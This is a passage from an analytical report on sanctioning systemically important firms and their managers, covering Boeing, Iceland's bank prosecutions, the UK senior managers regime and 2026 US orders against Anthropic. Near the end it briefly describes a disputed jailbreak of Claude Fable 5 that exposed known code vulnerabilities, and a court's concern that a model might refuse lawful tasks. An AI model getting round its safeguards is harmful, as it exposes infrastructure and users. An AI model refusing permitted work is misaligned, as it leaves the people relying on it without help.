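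The 2024 plea is better evidence, because Boeing was just as important to airlines and the military in July 2024, when the department was prepared to seek a conviction, as in May 2025, when the department gave up on one. Boeing's importance alone therefore cannot explain that decision. Weak evidence cannot explain it either, since the department had the same signed confession on both dates.

The department's priorities did change. It dropped its demand for a guilty plea after President Trump took office (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). On May 12, 2025, the day negotiators reached the outline of the new settlement, the head of its criminal division issued new guidance on when companies need monitors. The department cited that guidance to explain why Boeing did not need one. The change of policy and the judge's rejection of the plea, which reopened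 the negotiations, best explain the outcome. The new officials may also have valued Boeing as a manufacturer and exporter, but no published document shows this.

Boeing's importance may better explain why neither administration sought a penalty that would have interrupted deliveries or excluded the company from defense work, and why the fine in the proposed plea was the same as the one Boeing had paid in 2021.

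### The cap on 737 MAX production

The FAA, by contrast, capped Boeing's production of MAX planes at 38 a month in January 2024, less than three weeks after the door plug accident. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines.

Like the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo, this limit restricted growth but did not reduce existing business. If a plane sells for $50 million, four more a month would bring in $2.4 billion a year, almost ten times the 2025 criminal fine. The limit cost Boeing much less than that because quality problems and a seven-week strike kept production below 38 a month for most of this period anyway. Boeing also had a long backlog of orders, so a sale it could not make one year would often come later.

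The FAA's production cap made airlines wait longer for planes, and few could turn to Airbus. But a halt to all production would have hurt them far more and threatened suppliers that depend on the MAX. Convicting Boeing for an old fraud mainly deters future crimes, while slowing a badly run factory can immediately reduce the number of defective planes, so the FAA could justify the cap even if it deterred nobody. For the same reason, regulators grounded the whole MAX fleet for 20 months after the second crash, which cost Boeing many times more than the 2021 fine.

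Ordinary penalties for the door plug accident have been small. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some of them connected with the accident. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to reconsider his decision barring punitive damages in a mother and son's lawsuit over the accident (Riley 2026, *Boeing Blowout Plaintiffs Can't Restore Punitive Damages Ask*).

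## Punishing managers instead of organizations

The only person to stand trial over the 737 MAX deception was a Boeing test pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. No executive faced charges. Boeing was hard to punish because its customers needed its planes, but they did not need any particular executive. Hardouin (2017) makes the same point about HSBC's settlement in *Too big to fail, too big to jail*, arguing that systemic risk comes from institutions rather than individuals, so it is no reason to spare the people who run them.

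### The argument and where it can fail

The case for punishing managers rests on four premises:

1. Punishing a systemic firm hurts the public because the firm's work stops.
2. The work continues if one manager leaves, because someone else can take over the job.
3. The enforcer will therefore punish a guilty manager, and managers know it.
4. Managers who fear punishment will keep the firm within the law.

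In the game at the start of this report, closing the firm cost the public 50 and provided deterrence worth 8. If removing a manager costs the public only 1 and deters violations just as well, the enforcer will remove the manager. A manager who would gain a bonus of 1 from the violation but lose 10 if punished will obey when she thinks the chance of punishment is above 10 percent.

Personal penalties can also avoid the ceiling on fines. In Werle's example, where the chance of discovery is 10 percent, it would take a $5 billion fine to deter the bank. If the responsible manager stands to gain a $2 million bonus, a penalty she considers as bad as losing $20 million would be enough to deter her. Few managers could pay that much, but many would consider several years in prison at least as bad.

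The second premise usually holds. Regulators removed Continental Illinois's top managers and board in 1984, and the bank stayed open. A small firm built around its founder might not survive losing that person, but it is less likely to be systemically important.

The third premise is weaker, because an enforcer may be willing to punish a manager but unable to prove who was responsible. In a large bank, a new product may pass through several committees and a legal review, and everyone involved can say they relied on the others. Criminal courts usually also require proof of intent. If the authorities discover half of all violations and can prove a manager's guilt in a tenth of those cases, the chance of punishment is 5 percent, and the manager in the example breaks the law.

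The firm can also compensate her for the risk. A 5 percent chance of losing 10 costs her 0.5 on average, and a firm that gains 4 from the violation can afford to add that to her pay. Insurance for directors and officers often covers legal costs and civil settlements, though generally not penalties for deliberate crimes. British regulators forbid firms from paying their employees' fines. Prison and professional bans are harder to insure against, but the firm can still pay her more in advance.

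Convicting a manager may leave the firm's incentives unchanged, since the next manager inherits the same sales targets and bonus plan. The firm may also steer investigators toward a junior employee. Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, spent five and a half years in prison after being convicted of rigging the benchmark interest rate LIBOR. Britain's Supreme Court quashed his conviction in July 2025 because the judge had misdirected the jury. Prosecuting an individual causes little collateral damage, which makes it easier to punish the guilty but also gives prosecutors one less reason to hesitate over a doubtful case.

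### Iceland's special prosecutor

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within days of each other in October 2008, and parliament created a special prosecutor's office to investigate possible crimes. Nobody applied when the job was first advertised, according to RTÉ, and it went to Ólafur Hauksson, a policeman from a small fishing village. Gunnarsson and Stefánsson (2020), in *Criminal Proceedings in the Wake of the Icelandic Banking Crisis*, report that his office handled 806 cases from 2009 to 2015, 208 of them directly related to the crisis. It spent about 6 billion krónur, or roughly $150 per inhabitant.

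In many of the crimes, a bank lent money to buyers of its own shares. The purchases supported the share price, but the borrower often had no other substantial assets and could not repay the loan if the price fell anyway. Prosecutors treated the price support as market manipulation and the loans as criminal breach of trust, an offense that can cover reckless lending. A court could impose up to a year in prison even if prosecutors could not prove that a manager meant to enrich anyone.

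In February 2015 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld prison sentences of four to five and a half years for three executives and the second-largest shareholder of Kaupthing, one of the three banks, according to Manx Radio's *Former Kaupthing executives have prison sentences upheld*. In a second case, prosecutors alleged that Kaupthing's purchases of its own shares made up more than 42 percent of the trading in them in the year before it failed, according to Vísir. The district court convicted seven of the nine defendants, and the Supreme Court later found all nine guilty, according to The Independent's *Iceland to sentence ninth banker found guilty of market manipulation* (2016).

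Lower courts convicted the chief executives of all three banks, though not every conviction survived on appeal. By 2016, about 20 bankers had received prison sentences, mostly of three to five years, according to Gunnlaugsson (2016). By the time the final prosecution began in October 2018, more than 30 people had been sentenced to a combined 99 years, an average of about three years each, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iceland seeks closure 10 years after financial crash*. Some of the Kaupthing prisoners left prison after about a year, when a new law allowed electronic monitoring. In at least two cases, the European Court of Human Rights found that the defendants had been denied an impartial court, because a Supreme Court judge had held shares in the failed bank or had a son who worked for it.

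Iceland's courts showed that prosecutors can convict managers even when responsibility is shared and intent is hard to prove. But the banks had already failed, so prosecutors did not have to fear causing their collapse. The state had also moved the banks' domestic business to new banks under new management, which Gunnarsson and Stefánsson say made the investigation easier. At a bank that is still open, the suspects or their colleagues may control the evidence.

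### The United States and the Yates memorandum

By 2013 the Justice Department had filed nearly 10,000 financial fraud cases in three years, but according to Foster, none was against a senior executive of a systemic firm for a crime that stemmed from the 2008 crisis. The best-known conviction was that of Kareem Serageldin, a Credit Suisse trading manager sentenced to 30 months in prison for hiding losses on mortgage bonds. By contrast, more than 800 bank officials went to jail after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Many of their institutions had failed and come under government control, so investigators had access to the records, as in Iceland.

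One explanation for the difference is that much of the conduct before 2008 was reckless but legal, because banks had disclosed the risks to professional investors and had their lawyers approve the sales. Others point to the complexity of the cases or the banks' better-paid lawyers. Foster considers fear of economic harm the main reason for not prosecuting the banks. It is a less convincing reason for not prosecuting bankers, since the Justice Department said it ignored such consequences when charging individuals. But a company is liable for its employees' crimes under American law, so convicting a chief executive could also prove much of the case against the bank. A prosecutor who was afraid to convict the bank might therefore hesitate to charge its chief executive.

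The evidence that intent was hard to prove is more direct. In 2009 a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns hedge fund managers, although prosecutors had emails in which the managers expressed doubts about funds they were recommending to investors. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, argued in 2014 that difficulty proving intent was not a good enough excuse, because the law also covers executives who deliberately avoid learning about a fraud. He partly blamed prosecutors' habit of settling with companies instead of building cases against individuals. Both explanations are plausible, since a settlement brings in money within months, while a case against an executive can take years and end in acquittal.

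The Justice Department tried to change this habit in September 2015 with a memorandum by the deputy attorney general, Sally Yates. Under the memorandum, a company would get no credit for cooperating unless it identified everyone involved in the misconduct and handed over all relevant facts about them. Prosecutors were to focus on individuals from the start. They could not normally protect individuals as part of a settlement with the company, and they needed a plan for the individual cases before settling.

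The memorandum addressed the problem of evidence, because a large company can often find out who approved a decision more easily than the government can. But it relied on managers to investigate their own organization, and they could name many people without implicating those at the top. In 2018 the department relaxed the rule to cover only people substantially involved, and in 2021 it restored the original version. The continued fall in federal white-collar prosecutions after 2015 is a poor test of the policy, because most of those prosecutions have nothing to do with large companies.

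### Named responsibilities in Britain

Britain tried to decide in advance who would be responsible if something went wrong. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime started in 2016 with 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, and expanded to 546 insurers in 2018 and about 48,000 other firms in 2019, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2020). The FCA enforces it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

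Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which lists the areas they are in charge of. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regulator must show that the manager's steps were inadequate, but it does not have to prove intent. The government dropped an earlier plan that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably. Under a separate law, a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can be sentenced to up to seven years in prison, but nobody has gone to prison under it.

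The regime has led to few penalties. By 2023 the FCA had opened 64 investigations and taken one enforcement action, according to IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*, though more than half were still open. Later FCA figures cover 30 investigations of senior managers closed since the start of 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure, none in a ban, and 28 without formal action. The FCA opened 11 new investigations in 2023 and one in 2024, up to November.

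These penalties include cases brought by both regulators:

| Manager | Firm | Misconduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer | TSB | Poor oversight of a move to a new computer system | £81,620 |
| Mark Hunter, chief executive | Wyelands Bank | Weak controls on large loans and record-keeping | £118,808 |
| Jes Staley, chief executive | Barclays | Approving a misleading letter to the FCA | £1.1 million and a ban |
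| Paul Taylor, chief executive | Blue Horizon | Falsifying documents to buy a bank | £489,000 and a ban |
| Jeffrey Dawkins, chief executive | Vector Wealth | Acting as a front for a disqualified director | £269,333 and a ban |

Abarca's case, the first under the conduct rules for senior managers, shows how the duty to take reasonable steps works. TSB's move to its new system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to check whether the bank's main supplier was ready. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) stresses the importance of his Statement of Responsibilities. According to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action for breach*, TSB itself paid about £48.5 million. That was almost 600 times as much as Abarca paid. The Bank of England announced Hunter's fine, the second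 of this kind.

The other three managers lost their careers in finance, or at least their right to senior jobs, for misleading regulators. The FCA's *CEO banned for false and misleading statements* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026) describe the cases of Taylor and Dawkins, who ran small firms. Barclays is the only systemic bank in the table.

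Staley had approved a letter in which Barclays told the FCA that he was not close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had ended contact well before joining the bank. Emails showed he had called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends and had been in touch with him days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the FCA's decisions, found that he had acted recklessly and upheld his ban from senior roles. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) quotes the tribunal's reasoning that the FCA must be able to rely on what senior managers tell it.

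Barclays named a new chief executive the day Staley left in 2021, and the ban did its customers no harm. The case supports the premise that managers are replaceable. But a false statement contradicted by emails is much easier to prove than negligent risk-taking, and Staley's misconduct did not involve the bank's loans or trading. The FCA and PRA also fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter, and he kept his job.

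The government now wants to halve the regime's regulatory burden on firms. It began a consultation in July 2025 and set out its plans in its response, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Firms would no longer have a statutory duty to certify less senior staff every year, and for some senior jobs they could notify the regulator of an appointment instead of seeking approval. Most of the 58 respondents, who included many financial firms, supported removing the certification rules from the law, but a minority feared that this would weaken accountability.

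Some changes did not need legislation. In April 2026 the regulators announced that they would cut the number of certification roles by about 15 percent and raise by 30 percent many of the size thresholds above which firms face stricter rules (FCA, 2026). HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that a bill containing the larger changes entered the House of Lords in May and had reached the committee stage by the end of June.

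The bill keeps the duty of reasonable steps, but it removes the legal requirement for Statements of Responsibilities and lets the regulators decide when firms need them. This could matter more than the end of annual certificates, because without a clear record, investigators would again have to work out who was in charge after a failure had happened.

### Whether personal liability changes behavior

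Good evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England, where states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed than those who married before. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) found that banks run by the better-protected bankers borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest for bankers with wealthy wives, which suggests that liability was the cause. However, these bankers risked their household's wealth, while a modern executive usually faces a fine that is small compared with past earnings.

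Deferred pay is meant to put more of those earnings at risk. Suppose a banker receives a $1 million bonus in each of four years for loans that go bad in the fifth. If the bank pays the bonuses immediately, he keeps $4 million. If it holds back half of each bonus for five years, it can cancel $2 million. A *clawback* requires him to return money he has already received. Neither measure requires the public to give up the bank's services, and the bank may not need to prove a crime.

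The timing of executive pay was a problem before 2008. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took about $1.4 billion out of their firm through cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers took about $1 billion. But paying executives in shares may not make them careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and possibly worse. This makes sense if creditors expect a rescue, because shareholders can then gain from risk too.

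Deferring managers' pay for longer is not always better. In a model by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, moderate deferral can make managers more careful in some conditions, but very strict requirements make them less careful. Managers value delayed pay less, so rewarding them for careful risk management costs the bank more, and the bank may choose to encourage less of it. British regulators shortened the required deferral for senior bankers to four years in October 2025.

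Clawbacks also depend on someone being willing to use them. Wells Fargo's board took back or canceled more than $100 million in pay from two top executives over the fake-accounts scandal, but only after it became public. Withheld pay can add to an official penalty, as it did for Staley. The FCA had proposed a fine of £1.8 million, but the tribunal reduced it to £1.1 million because Barclays had since refused him deferred shares, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

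There is less evidence on the effects of assigning responsibilities to named managers. Most firms surveyed for a 2020 PRA review said the British regime had improved behavior, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor this.

### The Swiss proposal

Switzerland plans to combine named responsibilities with clawbacks in response to Credit Suisse's collapse. The responsibility rules in its August 2026 package would cover banks with 250 or more employees, according to the Swiss Federal Council. At systemic banks, the most senior or highest-paid managers would also have to wait for part of their variable pay and could lose it later. CMS's *Switzerland's Too Big To Fail regulatory package* (2026) says the responsibility rules follow the British model.

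An earlier outline covered the board, the executive committee, and the heads of control functions and main business divisions (Schellenberg Wittmer, *Switzerland intends to move towards a Senior Managers Regime*, 2025). This would let FINMA punish the people who set a bank's strategy, rather than closing a bank it dares not close or punishing employees too junior to have set that strategy. The Swiss Bankers Association warned that the wider package could turn FINMA into a "super-authority" (Burroughes, *Regulation Proposals Fail To Calm Swiss Banks' Worries*, 2026). The consultation ended on November 19, 2026, and parliament must still approve the rules.

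### Executives in AI law

The main AI laws in force in late 2026 punish companies rather than named executives. The European Union's AI Act places duties on those who provide or use AI systems, usually companies, and sets fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. Neither law requires a company to name an executive who is personally liable for a particular risk.

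China's rules for generative AI refer to general cybersecurity and data laws, which allow fines on the managers directly responsible as well as on the company. Investigators still have to work out who those managers are. When the regulator demands information under Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots, it can require the company to name a senior manager. That manager can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the company answers properly, but not for harm the chatbot causes.

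Financial rules can also make an executive answerable for an AI system. If a British bank uses AI to approve loans, the senior manager in charge of lending still has the same duty to take reasonable steps. The Mills Review, a 2026 report on AI in retail finance, describes this personal accountability as an important check on firms that would otherwise treat penalties as a cost of growth. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), nobody who responded to the review wanted to change the basic model, but the review found that the model comes under strain as AI systems become more autonomous. If employees only monitor a system that makes thousands of decisions by itself, it may be clear which manager is responsible, but she may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The review calls for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps in such cases. Without it, a regulator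 may also struggle to prove that she should have acted differently.

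## Two United States orders against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the United States government twice restricted the use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In late February the Department of Defense announced that it would label the company a "supply chain risk" and gave its staff and contractors six months to stop using Claude. This order cut the government off from a tool that its own armed forces relied on. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Claude models, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone the same evening. Most of the people who lost access were private customers.

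### Punishment or precaution

Whether either order was a punishment is disputed. The Pentagon describes its order as a precaution against a supplier that might withhold its product when the military needed it. An official quoted in Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that this made the company a risk because the Pentagon's supply chain consists of weapons developers.

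Anthropic calls the same order retaliation for its public statements about AI safety. It told a court it had agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company also said these two had never affected a government mission. President Trump told Politico that he had "fired" Anthropic.

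The June order is harder to read as a penalty, and Anthropic itself called it a misunderstanding. Officials feared that hostile users could *jailbreak* the new models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return the model to general release as soon as possible. But the order came during the Pentagon dispute, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

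A government may take a precaution that does a lot of damage even if it deters nobody, as the aviation regulator did when it limited Boeing's production. The orders are therefore weak evidence of how much damage the government would accept purely to punish a company. They are better evidence of how much damage a cut-off does and to whom, since that doesn't depend on the government's motive.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

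Claude was the first advanced AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Anthropic says it began supporting classified government work in June 2024 and that the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025. In July 2025, Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract. Michael later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

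Much of this reliance involved the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir operates for the Pentagon. Analysts use it to review satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of a BBC investigation, the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for commanders. A Reuters report from the spring, carried by Military Times, adds that many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows had been written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of its own software.

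Claude had become an *embedded AI system*, meaning that removing it would interrupt work that depended on it. People depended on what they had built around the model as much as on the model's quality. A team that had built an AI agent with Claude to search its files would lose the agent even if a competitor's model were just as good.

### A six-month phase-out during a war

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the phase-out on February 27, 2026. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Formal notices under two laws followed in early March, and a Pentagon memo of March 6 allowed exemptions where no alternative to Claude existed.

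The delay and the exemptions made the order much cheaper to carry out. Suppose replacing Claude in one system takes six months, and each month without a working tool costs the department 10 in lost work. An immediate ban would cost 60 in lost work plus the price of the replacement. If staff can keep using Claude until the replacement is ready, the department pays only for the replacement. New York's bank regulator had delayed its restrictions on BNP Paribas for a similar reason.

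A phase-out leaves the supposed risk in place. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations against Iran after deciding that Anthropic was a danger to national security. Critics could take this as a sign that the danger was not real. The Pentagon's position is easier to defend if the danger was that Anthropic might one day restrict the model further. That risk builds up over years, whereas withdrawing the tool during a war would have done immediate damage. On either view, the continued use is good evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude. One expert quoted by Reuters called it "the clearest signal" of how much the Pentagon valued the tool.

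The designation also had a limited scope. Amodei argued that the law covered Claude's use in defense contract work, not a contractor's other work. Microsoft kept offering Claude to customers outside the Defense Department. A contractor could therefore lose Claude on a missile project but keep it for its civilian business, which reduced the damage to companies outside the dispute.

### Staff who expected the order to be reversed

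Many people inside the Pentagon did not want to give Claude up. An IT contractor told Reuters that career technology staff hated the move because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor thought Claude was the best model available and that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said staff had gone back to searching large datasets in Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had handled. Another senior official acknowledged that developers were frustrated but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

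Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. This was reasonable for anyone who doubted the order would last. Suppose moving a team's work takes 10 days of effort if the team starts now and 14 if it rushes at the end. A manager who sees an even chance of a settlement expects to spend an average of 7 days if she waits, so she waits. She would start now only if she thought the ban had more than a 71 percent chance of surviving.

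In the earlier cases the firm doubted that the enforcer would follow through, but here the enforcer's own employees did. Their doubt made following through harder, because every team that waited still depended on Claude as the deadline approached. Contractors faced the same choice, and Reuters described them weighing a quick move to OpenAI, Google or xAI against a withdrawal that would let them return to Claude easily if the Pentagon reversed its decision.

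Security certification was another reason to expect delay. Any system that runs on a classified network needs approval, and a replacement needs its own. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security and has helped the military adopt chatbots, estimated that this could take 12 to 18 months. On that estimate, some systems would not have been ready until 2027.

### The migration

The Pentagon moved faster than that. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago".

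On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. This statement came about seven months after Hegseth's announcement and more than five weeks after his deadline. A spokesperson confirmed it to MeriTalk without mentioning any exceptions.

In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, people familiar with the matter gave a different account. They said the department had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. One said employees had used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

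These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the official spoke about October 5 and the BBC's sources about the preceding week. Michael had also acknowledged in September that a tenth of the work still ran on Claude. The accounts are hardest to reconcile on Maven, where the BBC's sources described Claude as embedded. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, thought this was why removal had taken until October. Michael had a reason to make the change look quick and easy, while some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred Claude. Both sides agree that the department missed its deadline.

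Michael's later remarks leave some doubt about how complete the removal was. When CNBC asked him on November 20 whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". That answer is narrower than the October statement, though he may have been speaking loosely.

There is little hard evidence of how much the change harmed the Pentagon's work. Michael said soldiers who used Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Another official told Vincent that tasks that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes at home with a Claude subscription he paid for himself. He blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his inbox, so his comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the new models.

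Most of the work took less time than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated. The department may have hurried the approvals, or his figure may have described the hardest systems. Predictions of collateral damage often come from people who know the existing system well and would rather keep it. In this case they were right that the change would take longer than planned, but a government that had treated the longest estimate as fixed might never have issued the order.

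The migration also made the next removal easier. The Pentagon now has contracts with several suppliers, and Michael said his main goal was to have multiple models because the industry's leader changes so often. In the game at the start of this report, a good substitute cut the public cost of closure from 50 to 5. Here the enforcer created the substitutes itself by paying once for certification and rebuilding. Replacing the military's Boeing tankers would take far longer because a competitor would have to build a new fleet.

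### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two March notices in separate courts and got opposite results. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on August 27, six months after Hegseth announced the phase-out. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In her view, the government wanted to make a public example of the company, which violated its right to free speech.

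The ruling did not stop the removal, because the other notice was still in force. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that notice by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered lawful and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law concerned what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. They had "no quarrel" with the California decision, which rested on a different law.

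*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticizes the second ruling. After the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, the majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. The majority also cited the Iran war as a reason for acting urgently without a full hearing first. The firm fears that the same reasoning could apply to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

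The judges in this ruling treated the military's reliance on AI as a reason to remove a supplier it could not fully control, whereas Boeing's importance to the military was a reason to spare Boeing. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

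Heavier reliance on Claude makes it more expensive for the Pentagon to leave, but it also increases the expected harm from staying. Suppose that moving one task to another model costs 1 unit, and that the Pentagon sees a 5 percent chance each year of a refusal that would do 30 units of harm for every task still running on Claude. The expected harm is then 1.5 units per task each year, which is more than the one-time cost of moving it, however many tasks there are. If the chance of a refusal were 1 percent, the expected harm would be 0.3 units per task each year, and it would take more than three years for the harm avoided to exceed the cost of moving. The case for removal therefore depends on how likely a refusal was, and Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about that.

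Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

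The administration has also been divided. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Trump met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude. On November 20 Michael said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk.

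While the designation stands, defense contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products on government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has assessed that figure, and the loss did not threaten the company's survival. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, a record for a stock market debut, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The government therefore never had to consider what would happen to Anthropic's other customers if the sanction destroyed the company.

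### The June export controls

Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has safeguards that stop ordinary users from doing things like hacking into infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as more capable than anything the company had released before. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic released it to a much smaller group of users.

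At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Export controls usually govern what leaves the country, but giving technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

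American citizens also lost access, although the order did not require it. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why*, it also asked Amazon Web Services, which sells access to Claude through its cloud, to withdraw both models in all regions. A longer deadline might have let Anthropic build an identity check and keep serving Americans. The government gave Anthropic's customers no notice, although it had given its own staff six months to stop using Claude.

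Anthropic disputed the reason for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood the jailbreak to consist of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, this exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and their letter contained no details of the security concern. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot judge how serious the jailbreak was.

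Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect. People using a chat window simply went back to a model they might have been using the week before. But companies whose software automatically selected Anthropic's newest model had to find and redirect every program that called Fable 5, including internal tools and automated agents that no employee was watching.

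In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown began.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them, according to a letter from Lutnick cited by DW. Bove reports that Anthropic would also give federal authorities its most powerful models to test before release and assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Fable 5 also came back limited in that it would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8, RANE (2026) reported.

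Anthropic agreed to the terms of the June order in less than three weeks but had not dropped its two restrictions on military use nine months after the Pentagon's order. The size of the loss may partly explain the difference, since the June order took the company's best product away from all of its customers. The June terms were also easier to accept. Anthropic had already argued publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models, whereas the Pentagon wanted it to allow uses it had refused on principle.

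### Why one removal took months and the other an evening

| | Pentagon designation | June export controls |
|---|---|---|
| How long users had had the models | About a year or more | Three days |
| Substitutes | Competitors' models, after testing and certification | Older Claude models, immediately |
| Who bore the cost | Pentagon staff, contractors and Anthropic | Customers worldwide and Anthropic |
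| Time until use stopped | About seven months | One evening |
| Status in November 2026 | In force | Lifted after 18 days |

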